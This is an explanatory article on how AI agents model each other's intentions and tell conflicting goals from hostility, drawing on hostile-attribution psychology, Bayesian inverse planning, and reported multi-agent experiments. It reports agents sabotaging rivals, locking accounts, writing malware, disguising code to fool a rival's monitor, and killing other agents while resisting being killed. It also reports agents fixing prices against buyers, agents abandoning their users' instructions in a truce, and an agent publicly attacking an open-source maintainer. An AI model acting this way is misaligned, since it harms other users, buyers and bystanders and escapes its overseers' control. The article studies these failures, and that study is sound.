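# How AI agents model each other's intentions, and how they can tell a conflict of goals from hostility

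## What it means for an AI agent to model another agent's intentions

Modeling another agent's intentions means working out what it is trying to achieve and predicting from that what it will do next. People do this whenever they share a road or an office. AI systems increasingly need the same ability because they now work alongside other AI systems in places such as shared codebases and markets, where different users' tasks sometimes conflict. A system that runs into such a conflict usually sees only the effects, such as a changed file or a stopped program. Before it can choose a sensible response, it has to form some view of who caused them and why.

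Three coding agents might each be told to move the same Python program on a server to a different language, one to Rust, one to TypeScript and one to Go, without being told about the others. The Rust agent rewrites the program, installs the new version, and returns to test it, but finds a TypeScript version running in its place. It reinstalls the Rust version, and a little later a Go version has replaced it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with the company's Claude models, in which the agents quickly assumed that the others were "purposefully impeding" their work. At first that assumption was wrong, because each agent only had a migration to carry out.

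All three are language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, files or messages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the model and a "harness", ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. The model learns about its surroundings only through what the harness passes to it, so the Rust agent sees a directory listing that looks wrong but never sees the TypeScript agent itself.

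Inferring the other agent's intentions from the directory listing takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to another agent and predict its behaviour from them. The term comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach, and let her choose among photographs, one of which showed the solution. They argued that to choose correctly, she had to see the person as wanting something. In the coding case, an agent with theory of mind would reason roughly as follows: some other agent is trying to move this program to TypeScript (a goal), it probably does not know about my instruction (a belief), and it will reinstall its version if I remove it (a prediction). Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it keeps choosing actions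 likely to bring it about and tries something else when they fail. This definition doesn't depend on whether language models have an inner life.

The three agents are rivals. A rival is another agent whose success at its task would prevent or reduce one's own, whether or not it wants one to fail. The three are rivals because they have incompatible goals, meaning goals that cannot all be achieved, since the one program cannot end up wholly in Rust, wholly in TypeScript and wholly in Go. They also disagree, which means that they differ over what should be done and show it in words or actions. They have shown it only in actions, since they have not exchanged a message. Agents can disagree without having incompatible goals, as when two agents with the same assignment argue about which software library to use. An agent is hostile if it wants another agent to lose as an end in itself, and not only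 as a side effect of its own goal or a step towards it.

### Harm as a side effect, a means or an end

Suppose the TypeScript agent installs its build, which wipes out the Rust version. The harm to the Rust agent is a side effect. The TypeScript agent would have run the same commands on a server with no Rust version, and it may not know that it has destroyed anything.

Now suppose that the TypeScript agent has noticed the Rust agent and disables that agent's user account to keep the TypeScript build up. This time it harms its rival deliberately, but as a means to complete the migration. If the Rust agent's user withdrew the Rust instruction, the TypeScript agent would have no further reason to keep the Rust agent out. An observer who saw only the locked account could easily mistake the lockout for malice.

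Harm counts as hostility only when it is an end, meaning that the other agent's failure is itself the goal. An agent that keeps deleting Rust files after its own version is safely installed, even though this sets back its own work and gains it nothing, would be hostile in this sense. So would an agent whose user had told it to make the Rust migration fail, because hostility doesn't require anger and can come from an ordinary instruction.

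The size of the damage is a poor guide to whether harm is a side effect, a means or the goal itself. A careless installation can destroy more work than deliberate sabotage. In Anthropic's experiment, agents disabled accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes, though their only goal was to complete a migration. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving an agent a separate directory may be enough to end harm that is a side effect. When harm is a means, the conflict lasts as long as the incompatible instructions do, and a person with authority over the project can end it by choosing a language. Neither step would satisfy an agent that wants the Rust version to fail, and such an agent would follow the Rust agent into the new directory.

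### Two errors and their costs

An agent can misjudge a rival by seeing hostility where there is none or by missing real hostility.

If the Rust agent wrongly assumes hostility, it wastes effort on defence, damages work that another user legitimately asked for, and passes up a settlement that a single message might have produced. Worse, it gives the other side a reason to fight back. *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, by the psychologists Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), discusses Robert Axelrod's computer simulations of repeated conflict. It says the simulations suggest, but do not prove, that interpreting ambiguous acts as benign helps to contain violence, while a policy of assuming hostility and retaliating leads to escalation and eventually to mutual destruction.

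Failing to recognize a hostile agent also does harm, because the victim keeps losing work and may reveal information that makes the next attack easier. Anthropic tested a related weakness by having a listener agent make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A scripted scout has no motives, so the test measured whether the listener noticed unreliability, not ill will. Still, an agent that doesn't notice when one source keeps contradicting the others is unlikely to notice a saboteur.

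A second experiment in the same report is evidence against simply making agents more suspicious. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. A single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time, but most models' groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of episodes, compared with about 85% for groups of Mythos 5. The less successful groups failed partly because members did not trust a lone dissenter enough. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering agents' overall level of trust fixes one failure and worsens the other.

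Elementary decision theory makes the trade-off more exact. Let p be the probability that the rival is hostile, F the cost of treating a harmless rival as hostile, and M the cost of treating a hostile one as harmless. Treating the rival as hostile has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is to say when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the agent should act on its suspicion only when hostility is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, a probability of one in ten is enough. The formula mainly shows that different responses need different thresholds. Backing up the Rust files does almost no harm if the other agent turns out to be harmless, so F is tiny and a faint suspicion justifies it. Locking a harmless agent out of the server stops legitimate work and invites retaliation, so F is large and the evidence of hostility has to be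 much stronger.

### Hostile attribution in people

For more than four decades, psychologists have studied people's tendency to see hostile intent where there is none. Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo named it hostile attribution bias in 1980, after showing aggressive boys aged 10 to 16 photographs of people and finding that some of the boys repeatedly saw hostile intent in the people pictured. Much of the later work uses short stories in which someone is harmed and the intent is unclear. In one, a child is walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps into him from behind, and he lands in a puddle. The researcher asks whether the other child did it by accident or on purpose, and how the listener would respond.

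Dodge and colleagues put ten such stories to children from twelve groups in nine countries, including China, Kenya and Sweden. The study enrolled 1,299 children at about age eight and followed them for four years, presenting the stories in the third. In 38.5% of the episodes, the children judged that the other child had acted on purpose. When they did, they predicted that they would react aggressively 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the same children saw an accident. This link held in all twelve groups. Even when the children saw hostile intent, they predicted a peaceful response about four times in five.

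These are predictions about imaginary events, and the design is correlational. Children with a stronger hostile bias later reported more aggressive behaviour of their own, even after the researchers controlled for earlier aggression, but the link to their mothers' reports of the children's aggression was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier aggression also predicted later bias, so influence may run in both directions. Nature Middle East (2015), reporting on the study, describes how aggression could strengthen the bias. Other people begin to react badly to an aggressive child, and their reactions confirm the child's belief that they are hostile, which is by then partly correct.

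The wider literature supports the association between hostile attribution and aggression more firmly than the causal claim. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found a positive link, although its size varied widely across studies. If hostile attributions cause aggression, training people to make fewer of them should reduce it. Dodge and colleagues cite earlier programmes that appeared to do so. But *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) reviewed trials of one kind of such training and found a significant reduction only in self-reported aggression, which may reflect what participants thought the researchers hoped to hear. On other measures the effect was small, and it disappeared when one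 study with an unusually large result was excluded.

In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) studied a milder judgement than hostility, the belief that an opponent is biased. People see those who disagree with them as biased, and this perception helps to explain why they take a confrontational approach to them. Participants who were prompted to see an adversary as biased responded with more conflict, which made them look more biased themselves and less deserving of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Their causal evidence is better than that of the children's stories because they manipulated the perception instead of only measuring it. The spiral can start without malice on either side. People also readily recognise and even overestimate bias in others while overlooking their own, as Pronin reviews in *Perception and misperception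 of bias in human judgment*, so each side is likely to think that the other started the quarrel.

### From people to AI agents

A bias in people can suggest hypotheses about AI agents, but it isn't evidence about them. Dodge and colleagues attribute differences in hostile bias to how communities bring up their children, perhaps in response to genuine threats and economic disadvantage. Language-model agents have no such history. They are trained on a great deal of human writing about feuds and sabotage, which might incline them towards hostile readings. But developers mostly test them in settings where the job is to follow a user's instructions, and Anthropic argues that this leaves them with little defence against anyone who exploits their trust. These two influences have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the psychology alone which would be stronger in a given situation.

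The human tests also leave out harm that is deliberate but not hostile, which is the situation that matters most in the coding case. Researchers who ask whether a child acted by accident or on purpose, and score "on purpose" as hostile, treat all deliberate harm as hostile. That is reasonable enough for a shove into a puddle, but the TypeScript agent replaced the Rust version on purpose and bore the Rust agent no ill will. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, a widely used test for adults, likewise sorts its fifteen scenarios into intentional, accidental and ambiguous ones. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can grade people's answers to it much as trained raters do. This means models can recognise hostile attribution in somebody else's text, but it doesn't establish what a model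 would conclude about its own missing files.

Research on humans offers some guesses about how a misreading might arise. As a graduate student in the 1970s, Dodge hypothesized that aggressive children would interpret their peers more benignly if they learned to see what others see. Van Dijk, Orobio De Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Was it meant to be mean?*, explored a related possibility, that young children who do not yet understand false beliefs judge an act by its visible outcome instead of by what the other person intended. An agent could fail in the same way, by assuming that because its version is gone, someone wanted it gone. Or it could be able to work out the TypeScript agent's instructions if a user asked, but not think to do so while reinstalling Rust. In the first case the agent would need to get better at inferring intentions, and in the second it would need to make a habit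 of it. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking some agents to explain the missing files before they act, leaving others unprompted, and comparing both the explanations and what the agents then do to their rivals.

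## What agents did when their tasks or interests collided

Anthropic did not run that comparison in its migration experiment, so the results show how agents behave when nobody prompts them to explain what they find. In each episode, the researchers started three copies of one Claude model in Claude Code, the company's harness for programming work. Each copy had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. All three could reach a fourth virtual machine, which ran a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests from the part people see. The researchers told each agent to migrate the backend to a different language, did not mention the other agents, and watched for four hours. They ran 120 episodes per model. The idea came from behaviour they had seen in real use, though they give no details of it.

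The incompatible instructions made a clash almost unavoidable. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared server, so they could change one another's access as well as the program. Without those rights, an agent might still have overwritten a rival's version, but locking the rival out would have been much harder.

### From a missing program to sabotage

Whichever model they ran on, the agents assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and soon began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. The sabotage became more aggressive as the episode went on, and Anthropic describes some of it as self-replicating malware. Some agents locked accounts, repeatedly killed rivals' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

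That disguise makes intentions harder to read than they are with two agents. If the TypeScript agent plants code that appears to come from the Go agent, the Rust agent may reason carefully from what it finds and still blame the wrong rival. It would need to work out who gains from the code or check which account installed it, but a locked-out agent may not be able to check anything.

Anthropic quotes private reasoning in which some of the saboteurs predicted what their rivals would look for. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's automatic monitor would leave it alone. An agent running on Opus 4.8 chose a harmless-looking name for a program that killed rival processes, because it expected a rival to search for such programs by name. But in the quoted passages, neither agent asks why the other side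 keeps reinstalling its version, or whether a message might stop it.

The agents' first assumption also became partly true as they acted on it. Once an agent had locked an account or disabled a program to protect its own migration, the others were right to think it was interfering with them on purpose, though they would still have been wrong to call it hostile. Anthropic says the models assumed deliberate obstruction, but this describes their general behaviour. It doesn't report how many agents held each belief, when they changed their minds, or how often an agent thought a rival was hostile.

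### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights or blocking their logins. It ended by passivity when all but one of the agents refused to continue. It ended in a truce when all three agreed on a resolution, whether that was standing down or something else. An episode was unsettled if none of these had happened when the four hours ran out.

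Force and passivity can both end with one language installed on the server and no agent contesting it, but they differ in what made the losing agents stop. The label "passivity" covers both agents that decided further escalation would do too much damage and agents that ran out of ideas. An unsettled episode is probably the worst outcome for anyone who depends on the backend, because the program may change language again at any moment.

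The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. Most of their episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved at the end. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. According to Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, Mythos 5 is one of two configurations of the same model. The other, Fable 5, is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the configuration with the 98% truce rate, is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

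A rate of 98% over 120 episodes is about 118 truces. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 94 to 99.5%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models, whose episodes mostly ended in other ways. The interval doesn't account for changes to the set-up, such as a different task or a rival built on another company's model.

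The rate also measures only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then restored their access, and the three agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often succeeded in locking others out before they resolved the conflict productively. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, also notes in *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* that the initial behaviour was still to attack and disable other systems. An hour of sabotage could still be a serious failure for a company with a live service, even if the agent apologised afterwards.

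The reversed lockouts are nonetheless some of the better evidence of restraint. When three agents are stuck, each may accept a truce because it can't win. But an agent that has already locked its rivals out could finish its migration undisturbed, and restoring their access puts that migration at risk. Something other than its literal instruction must have influenced its decision to restore access. It might have realised that its rivals had legitimate tasks of their own, or expected the people in charge to object to the lockout. Anthropic's published results don't show which explanation is correct.

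### Truces and a performance contest

The agents that reached a truce often stopped seeing the others' behaviour as hostile and came to see it as the result of conflicting instructions. They then had to tell one another this, and in many of the successful episodes they left messages where a programmer would look, such as the notes attached to code changes or plain text files. They apologised for their malicious behaviour, removed the malicious code, explained why their tasks conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a background program wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

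Removing the code is stronger evidence of a change than the apology. A language model can produce a convincing apology whether or not it will behave differently, but an agent that deletes its own defences makes itself easier to attack. Asking for a human also addresses the source of the conflict, since none of the agents had the authority to choose a language.

A Mythos Preview agent did not regard its rivals as malicious, but still considered removing their administrator access to protect the service. It described the step as "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable.

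In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the backend performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. When the Rust version won, the TypeScript and Go agents conceded and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. Agreeing to the test beforehand worked as a commitment device, because a losing agent could not easily object to a result it had promised to accept.

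The contest was less neutral than it looked. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed "an objective, verifiable criterion" and reasoned that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and its reasoning elsewhere included a warning not to look as if it was shopping for a favourable metric. Rust programs usually do well on tests of speed and memory use, but a test of how easily the existing staff could maintain the program might have favoured TypeScript or Go. The Rust agent needed a fairly good model of its rivals to find a proposal that served its own task and that it expected them to accept.

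Only one language could remain, and a performance test was a more sensible way to choose it than a series of lockouts. The agents could also check the result. But the user who asked for Go may have wanted it because the rest of the company's software was in Go, or because a customer required it. Performance might have mattered very little to that user, and the Go agent had no authority to trade away the instruction. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) raises this objection in its title. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both this kind of episode and one in which the agents stop and ask a person to decide. The 98% figure therefore measures agreement among agents, not the share of conflicts resolved to the users' satisfaction.

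### What might explain the difference between models

Anthropic's researchers suspect that successful coordination depends partly on "thoughtfulness", meaning whether a model consistently considers others' mental models, predicts their reactions, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. They attribute the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which they judged the most misaligned models in the experiment, to repeatedly failing to consider other agents' goals. They also raise an open question about autonomy. Developers want agents to finish difficult work without supervision, but also to stop and defer to a person when instructions are ambiguous, and the persistence that helps with the work can make an agent slower to stop.

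The experiment tested neither idea. Comparing prompted with unprompted agents on the same model would have tested thoughtfulness, but the researchers compared different models, which differ in many ways at once. Mythos 5 might reach more truces because it thinks about other agents' goals, but the same chart could also result if it were more willing to ask for help, more reluctant to leave damage behind, or better at writing a proposal that two other copies of itself will accept.

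A lack of foresight can't fully explain the poor performance. Opus 4.6 was in the worst-performing group, yet the quotation about disguising the Rust version shows that it worked out how its rival's monitor would react and planned around it. The agent may have predicted its rival's next move without considering what the rival was trying to achieve, or it may have understood the rival's goal and given it no weight.

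Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had a broader difficulty with coordination. The researchers asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game together, using a shared forum and code repository. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the common version. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged more of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents merged most of their changes while also working on shared files.

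No agent in the game-building groups was given a goal that required another agent to fail. The older models there wasted work, but Anthropic mentions no sabotage. The comparison with the migration experiment is imperfect, because the game-building agents also had a forum and instructions to work as a team. Still, the older models were poor at combining their work even with agents on their own side, which makes it less likely that their failures in the migration experiment came only from a readiness to see enemies.

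More capable models do not reliably behave better. The Mythos models were strong enough to lock their rivals out quickly, and they often did. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out a task and its willingness to settle conflicts can vary separately. The researchers add that every model they tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but was not disposed to act on this knowledge unprompted. This remark is mainly about their tests of trust and evidence, which involved lying sources and facts scattered among agents. It may well apply to the migration task too, but the researchers did not ask the migrating agents what they understood about one another before the fighting began.

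### Limits of the experiment

All the models came from one company, and in every episode the three agents were copies of the same model. Copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to a new branch of the code (a separate working version). Three similar agents could therefore escalate together, because each answers a provocation as the others would. They could also make peace more easily than a mixed group, because a proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more in their behavior, since they will have different histories and many will not be Claude models. The experiment doesn't show whether mixed groups would do better or worse than identical ones.

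The researchers also supplied the incompatible instructions and the administrator rights, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. Many organisations give agents fewer permissions, and a named project owner would probably notice three contradictory migration orders before anyone carried them out. But Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in deployment, and agents with broad access to a server are not unusual.

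Anthropic published the work as a research post without a full paper. The post summarises the agents' instructions, charts the endings by model, and includes selected quotations. This is enough to show that some agents disguised their programs and that some apologised, but readers can't count how often either happened. They also can't check whether two people would classify the same ending in the same way, which matters for cases such as a truce that followed a lockout.

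Related evidence from outside Anthropic is thin. ThaiCERT says the Anthropic results agree with findings Dreadnode presented at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, which suggested that models with insufficiently restricted permissions might modify code to defeat competing systems. This supports the general worry about access, but it doesn't replicate the migration experiment, and we can't use a second-hand description to compare truce rates or what the agents believed about each other.

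### Competition for shared resources

Agents can also collide when their tasks are compatible but draw on the same limited resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system that could handle only so much traffic. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent the system requests as often as thirty times a second. In one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent could harm the others as a side effect, without having any opinion of them, if it noticed that its jobs were not getting through and sent requests more often.

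A more aggressive case appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's own models. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home) describes the case in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Anthropic had set several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems and had accidentally let them share files, tools and a limited allowance of requests to outside services. Agents working independently killed others that shared these resources and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Killing an agent ordinarily means stopping the program that runs it, but IT之家 notes that Anthropic did not explain how the agents did it. The company considered the behaviour consistent with destructive action in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

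Unlike the migrating agents, these agents had compatible assigned goals, since one agent solving a mathematics problem correctly doesn't prevent another from doing so. They were rivals only because someone had put them in the same place with too little to share. Killing another agent would leave more for the survivor, which is enough to explain the behaviour as harm used as a means, whether or not the survivor thought the other agent meant it any harm.

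The attempts to avoid being killed also don't show whether the agents saw each other as hostile. An agent that sees others being stopped has good reason to protect itself, whatever it thinks about the motives of whoever is stopping them. Evidence that an agent thought another was hostile would have to come from its reasoning or messages, for instance a statement that the other agent was trying to ruin its work when that agent was only using the same files. The reported facts establish that the agents competed and acted destructively, but not what they believed about each other.

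Outside scrutiny of the case is also limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the report's treatment of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. They say they worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could therefore assess Anthropic's argument, but they did not independently examine the agents' records. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". However, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the change is little evidence of how seriously the company took the fight over shared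 resources.

Competing interests don't always lead to attacks. Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, an economic model in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. If n sellers with cost c all charge a price p and share sales of D units equally, each earns

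(p − c)D / n.

A seller that charges slightly less than the others can take all the sales and earn almost (p − c)D for a while. With four sellers, a unit cost c of 10, a price p of 14 and total sales D of 100 units, it earns almost 400 instead of 100. But if the others cut their prices in return, the price falls towards cost and the profit disappears.

When the researchers gave the agents a private channel, one agent pointed out in the first round that a price war would erode everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. They had correctly understood that their rivals wanted profit and did not want to ruin them. This understanding led them to cooperate in a way that hurt buyers, much as the truce between agents in the performance contest hurt two users.

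Unlike the migrating agents, the pricing agents knew about one another from the beginning and could share the gains from a higher price, whereas a backend can't be divided among three languages. Either difference might explain the contrast with the turf war, but Anthropic did not vary them separately. The pricing game does show that Claude agents don't treat every competitor as an enemy.

### An attack on a maintainer's motives

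In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who described the episode on his blog, closed the proposal because the project required a human who understood the code to take part in any contribution. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. It accused him of gatekeeping, searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and suggested that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his position. It later published an apology.

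This agent had much less excuse for a misreading than the Rust agent, which found only a missing program and had to guess the cause. Shambaugh had given his reason, and the rule applied to any agent that submitted code without a responsible human. The agent could have argued against the rule, as people in open-source projects do, but instead it attributed the refusal to a flaw in Shambaugh.

The agent's accusation that Shambaugh was insecure and self-interested is closer to the perception of bias that Kennedy and Pronin studied than to hostility in the strict sense. The article may also have been a tactic, since public pressure might have persuaded the project to accept the code. An agent could write such an article without any settled view of the maintainer's motives. The text alone doesn't show whether the agent mistakenly believed the accusation or made it because it was useful.

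The person who had set the agent up later came forward anonymously and described the project as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. This operator said that the agent worked with little supervision, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator also released the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right. Such instructions could easily turn an ordinary refusal into a public quarrel. Outsiders have to take the operator's word for much of this, and nobody ran the same agent with a milder personality file to see whether it would have accepted the rule.

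## Working out what another agent is trying to do

Before the Rust agent in the migration experiment can ask what a rival wants, it has to work out whether it has one.

### Noticing that another agent is there

The missing program has at least four possible explanations. A fault might be responsible, such as a scheduled job that keeps restoring the server from an old backup. A human colleague might have replaced the program for a reason nobody passed on. An outsider might have broken in. Or another agent might be doing its own task.

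The Rust agent can narrow these down with the tools it already has, by reading the server's logs, checking which account owns the new files, and listing the running programs. A restore job tends to run at regular times and bring back something old, whereas a TypeScript version that didn't exist yesterday must have come from someone who wanted it. Telling a person from an agent is harder, because an agent often works through its user's account. Speed helps a little, since whoever rebuilds a backend within minutes at four in the morning, several times over, is probably an agent.

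Anthropic's agents evidently managed this step, since they went on to target one another's accounts and programs, but they misjudged what the others wanted.

### Inverse planning

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives a mathematical account of how people interpret what others do. It introduces the account with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Planning means working out which actions will achieve a goal, and inverse planning means working out which goal would make the observed actions sensible.

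The calculation begins with a list of goals the other agent might have. Each gets a prior, P(goal), which is its probability before the observer has seen the agent do anything. The observer then works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this one did. This is the likelihood, P(actions | goal), where the vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two:

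P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood comes from a model of how the other agent plans. Baker and colleagues used a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, how those actions change the state, and what they cost. Their agents moved around simple mazes. At each step an agent could stay put or move in one of eight directions, and it paid a small cost until it reached its goal, so a sensible agent took the shortest route. To allow for imperfect planning, the model has agents choose the best action only most of the time, following what mathematicians call a softmax rule:

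P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal).

The value is higher when the action leads to the goal at a lower total cost, and β describes how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose one route's value is two units higher than another's. With β at 1, the agent takes the better route about 88% of the time. With β at 0.2, it takes that route only 60% of the time, so an observer learns much less from its choice.

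In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through such mazes and judged the figures' goals or predicted where they would go next. Baker and colleagues found that inverse planning predicted these judgements well, though they limit the claim to their simplified displays. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends the approach to social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent.

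The maze model assumes that the agent can see everything, so its beliefs always match reality, but an agent on a server may not see everything. If the Rust agent assumed that the TypeScript agent did, it would conclude that the TypeScript agent knew about the Rust version and chose to destroy it, when the TypeScript agent may never have looked and the destruction may have been a side effect. The coding case needs the fuller version of the model that Baker and colleagues sketch, in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can observe.

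It also needs a reasonable prior. People often get one from knowing a colleague's habits or reputation. Anthropic points out that agents currently enter such encounters with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. The Rust agent would have to rely on general facts, such as how many other agents have access to the server and how often the server's backup system malfunctions.

### What happens when an explanation is missing

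An agent's conclusion can depend heavily on which explanations it considers, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent installs its program and starts it running, then finds that something has overwritten it. This happens three times in a row. The chance of each overwrite is 0.1 if the cause is a fault and 0.9 if a hostile agent is at work.

Suppose the agent considers only these two explanations and starts with a probability of 0.95 for a fault and 0.05 for hostility. The chance of three overwrites is 0.1³, or 0.001, under a fault and 0.9³, or 0.729, under hostility. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.00095 for a fault and 0.03645 for hostility. Hostility makes up about 97% of the total, so its updated probability is about 0.97.

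The other agent might instead have a task of its own that requires replacing the program, in which case it would also overwrite each deployment with probability 0.9. With this possibility included, the prior for hostility is still 0.05, while the priors for a fault and a rival task are 0.80 and 0.15. The products are now 0.0008 for a fault, 0.10935 for a rival task and 0.03645 for hostility. The probability of a rival task is therefore about 75%, and the probability of hostility is about 25%.

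| Overwrites seen | Hostility, if the only alternative is a fault | Fault | Rival task | Hostility, with all three considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| 2 | 81% | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.5% | 75% | 25% |

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly in both versions and doesn't start out especially suspicious in either. In the two-explanation version, any evidence against a fault raises the probability of hostility. An agent can therefore weigh evidence without bias and still conclude that another agent is hostile, because it never considered that the other might have a rival task. If it locks the other agent out when the probability of hostility exceeds 50%, the right threshold when a false alarm is as bad as a miss, it would do so at 97% but not at 25%.

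Further overwrites would not lower the 25%. A rival and a saboteur are equally likely to overwrite the program, so the odds between them stay at the prior three to one however often it happens. Only evidence that one is more likely to produce than the other can shift those odds.

The example also treats the overwrites as independent, which is often wrong for faults. A misconfigured restore job that has removed the program once will probably do it again. If a fault were as likely as a rival to overwrite the program again after doing it once, the second and third overwrites would be no further evidence of a rival, and the chance of a fault would stay at 31%, where it was after the first.

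Anthropic's agents may have assumed deliberate obstruction so quickly because they didn't consider that another agent might have a rival task, or because their prior for hostility was too high. Giving some agents a list of possible explanations before they investigate could help distinguish the two. The list should help a good deal if the agents had failed to think of a rival task, but much less if they had thought of it and dismissed it.

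### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

Baker and colleagues could list every possible goal because they had built the mazes. Nobody can do that for a working server, where the other agent might be migrating a program, testing a backup or cleaning up old files. A language model can suggest possible goals from a description of the situation, and researchers have combined this with Bayesian inference.

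*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read a story, pick out what people did and said, and propose a small model of the mental states that seem relevant to the question. The language model also suggests a few possible values for each hidden state and estimates how well each fits the others and the observed actions. The system then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates to get an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state, such as a belief or a goal, and then an earlier moment in the story.

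In one example, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The system's first model leaves out this action and gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. Its revised model includes her action and her goal, which are evidence that she does, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were ruined.

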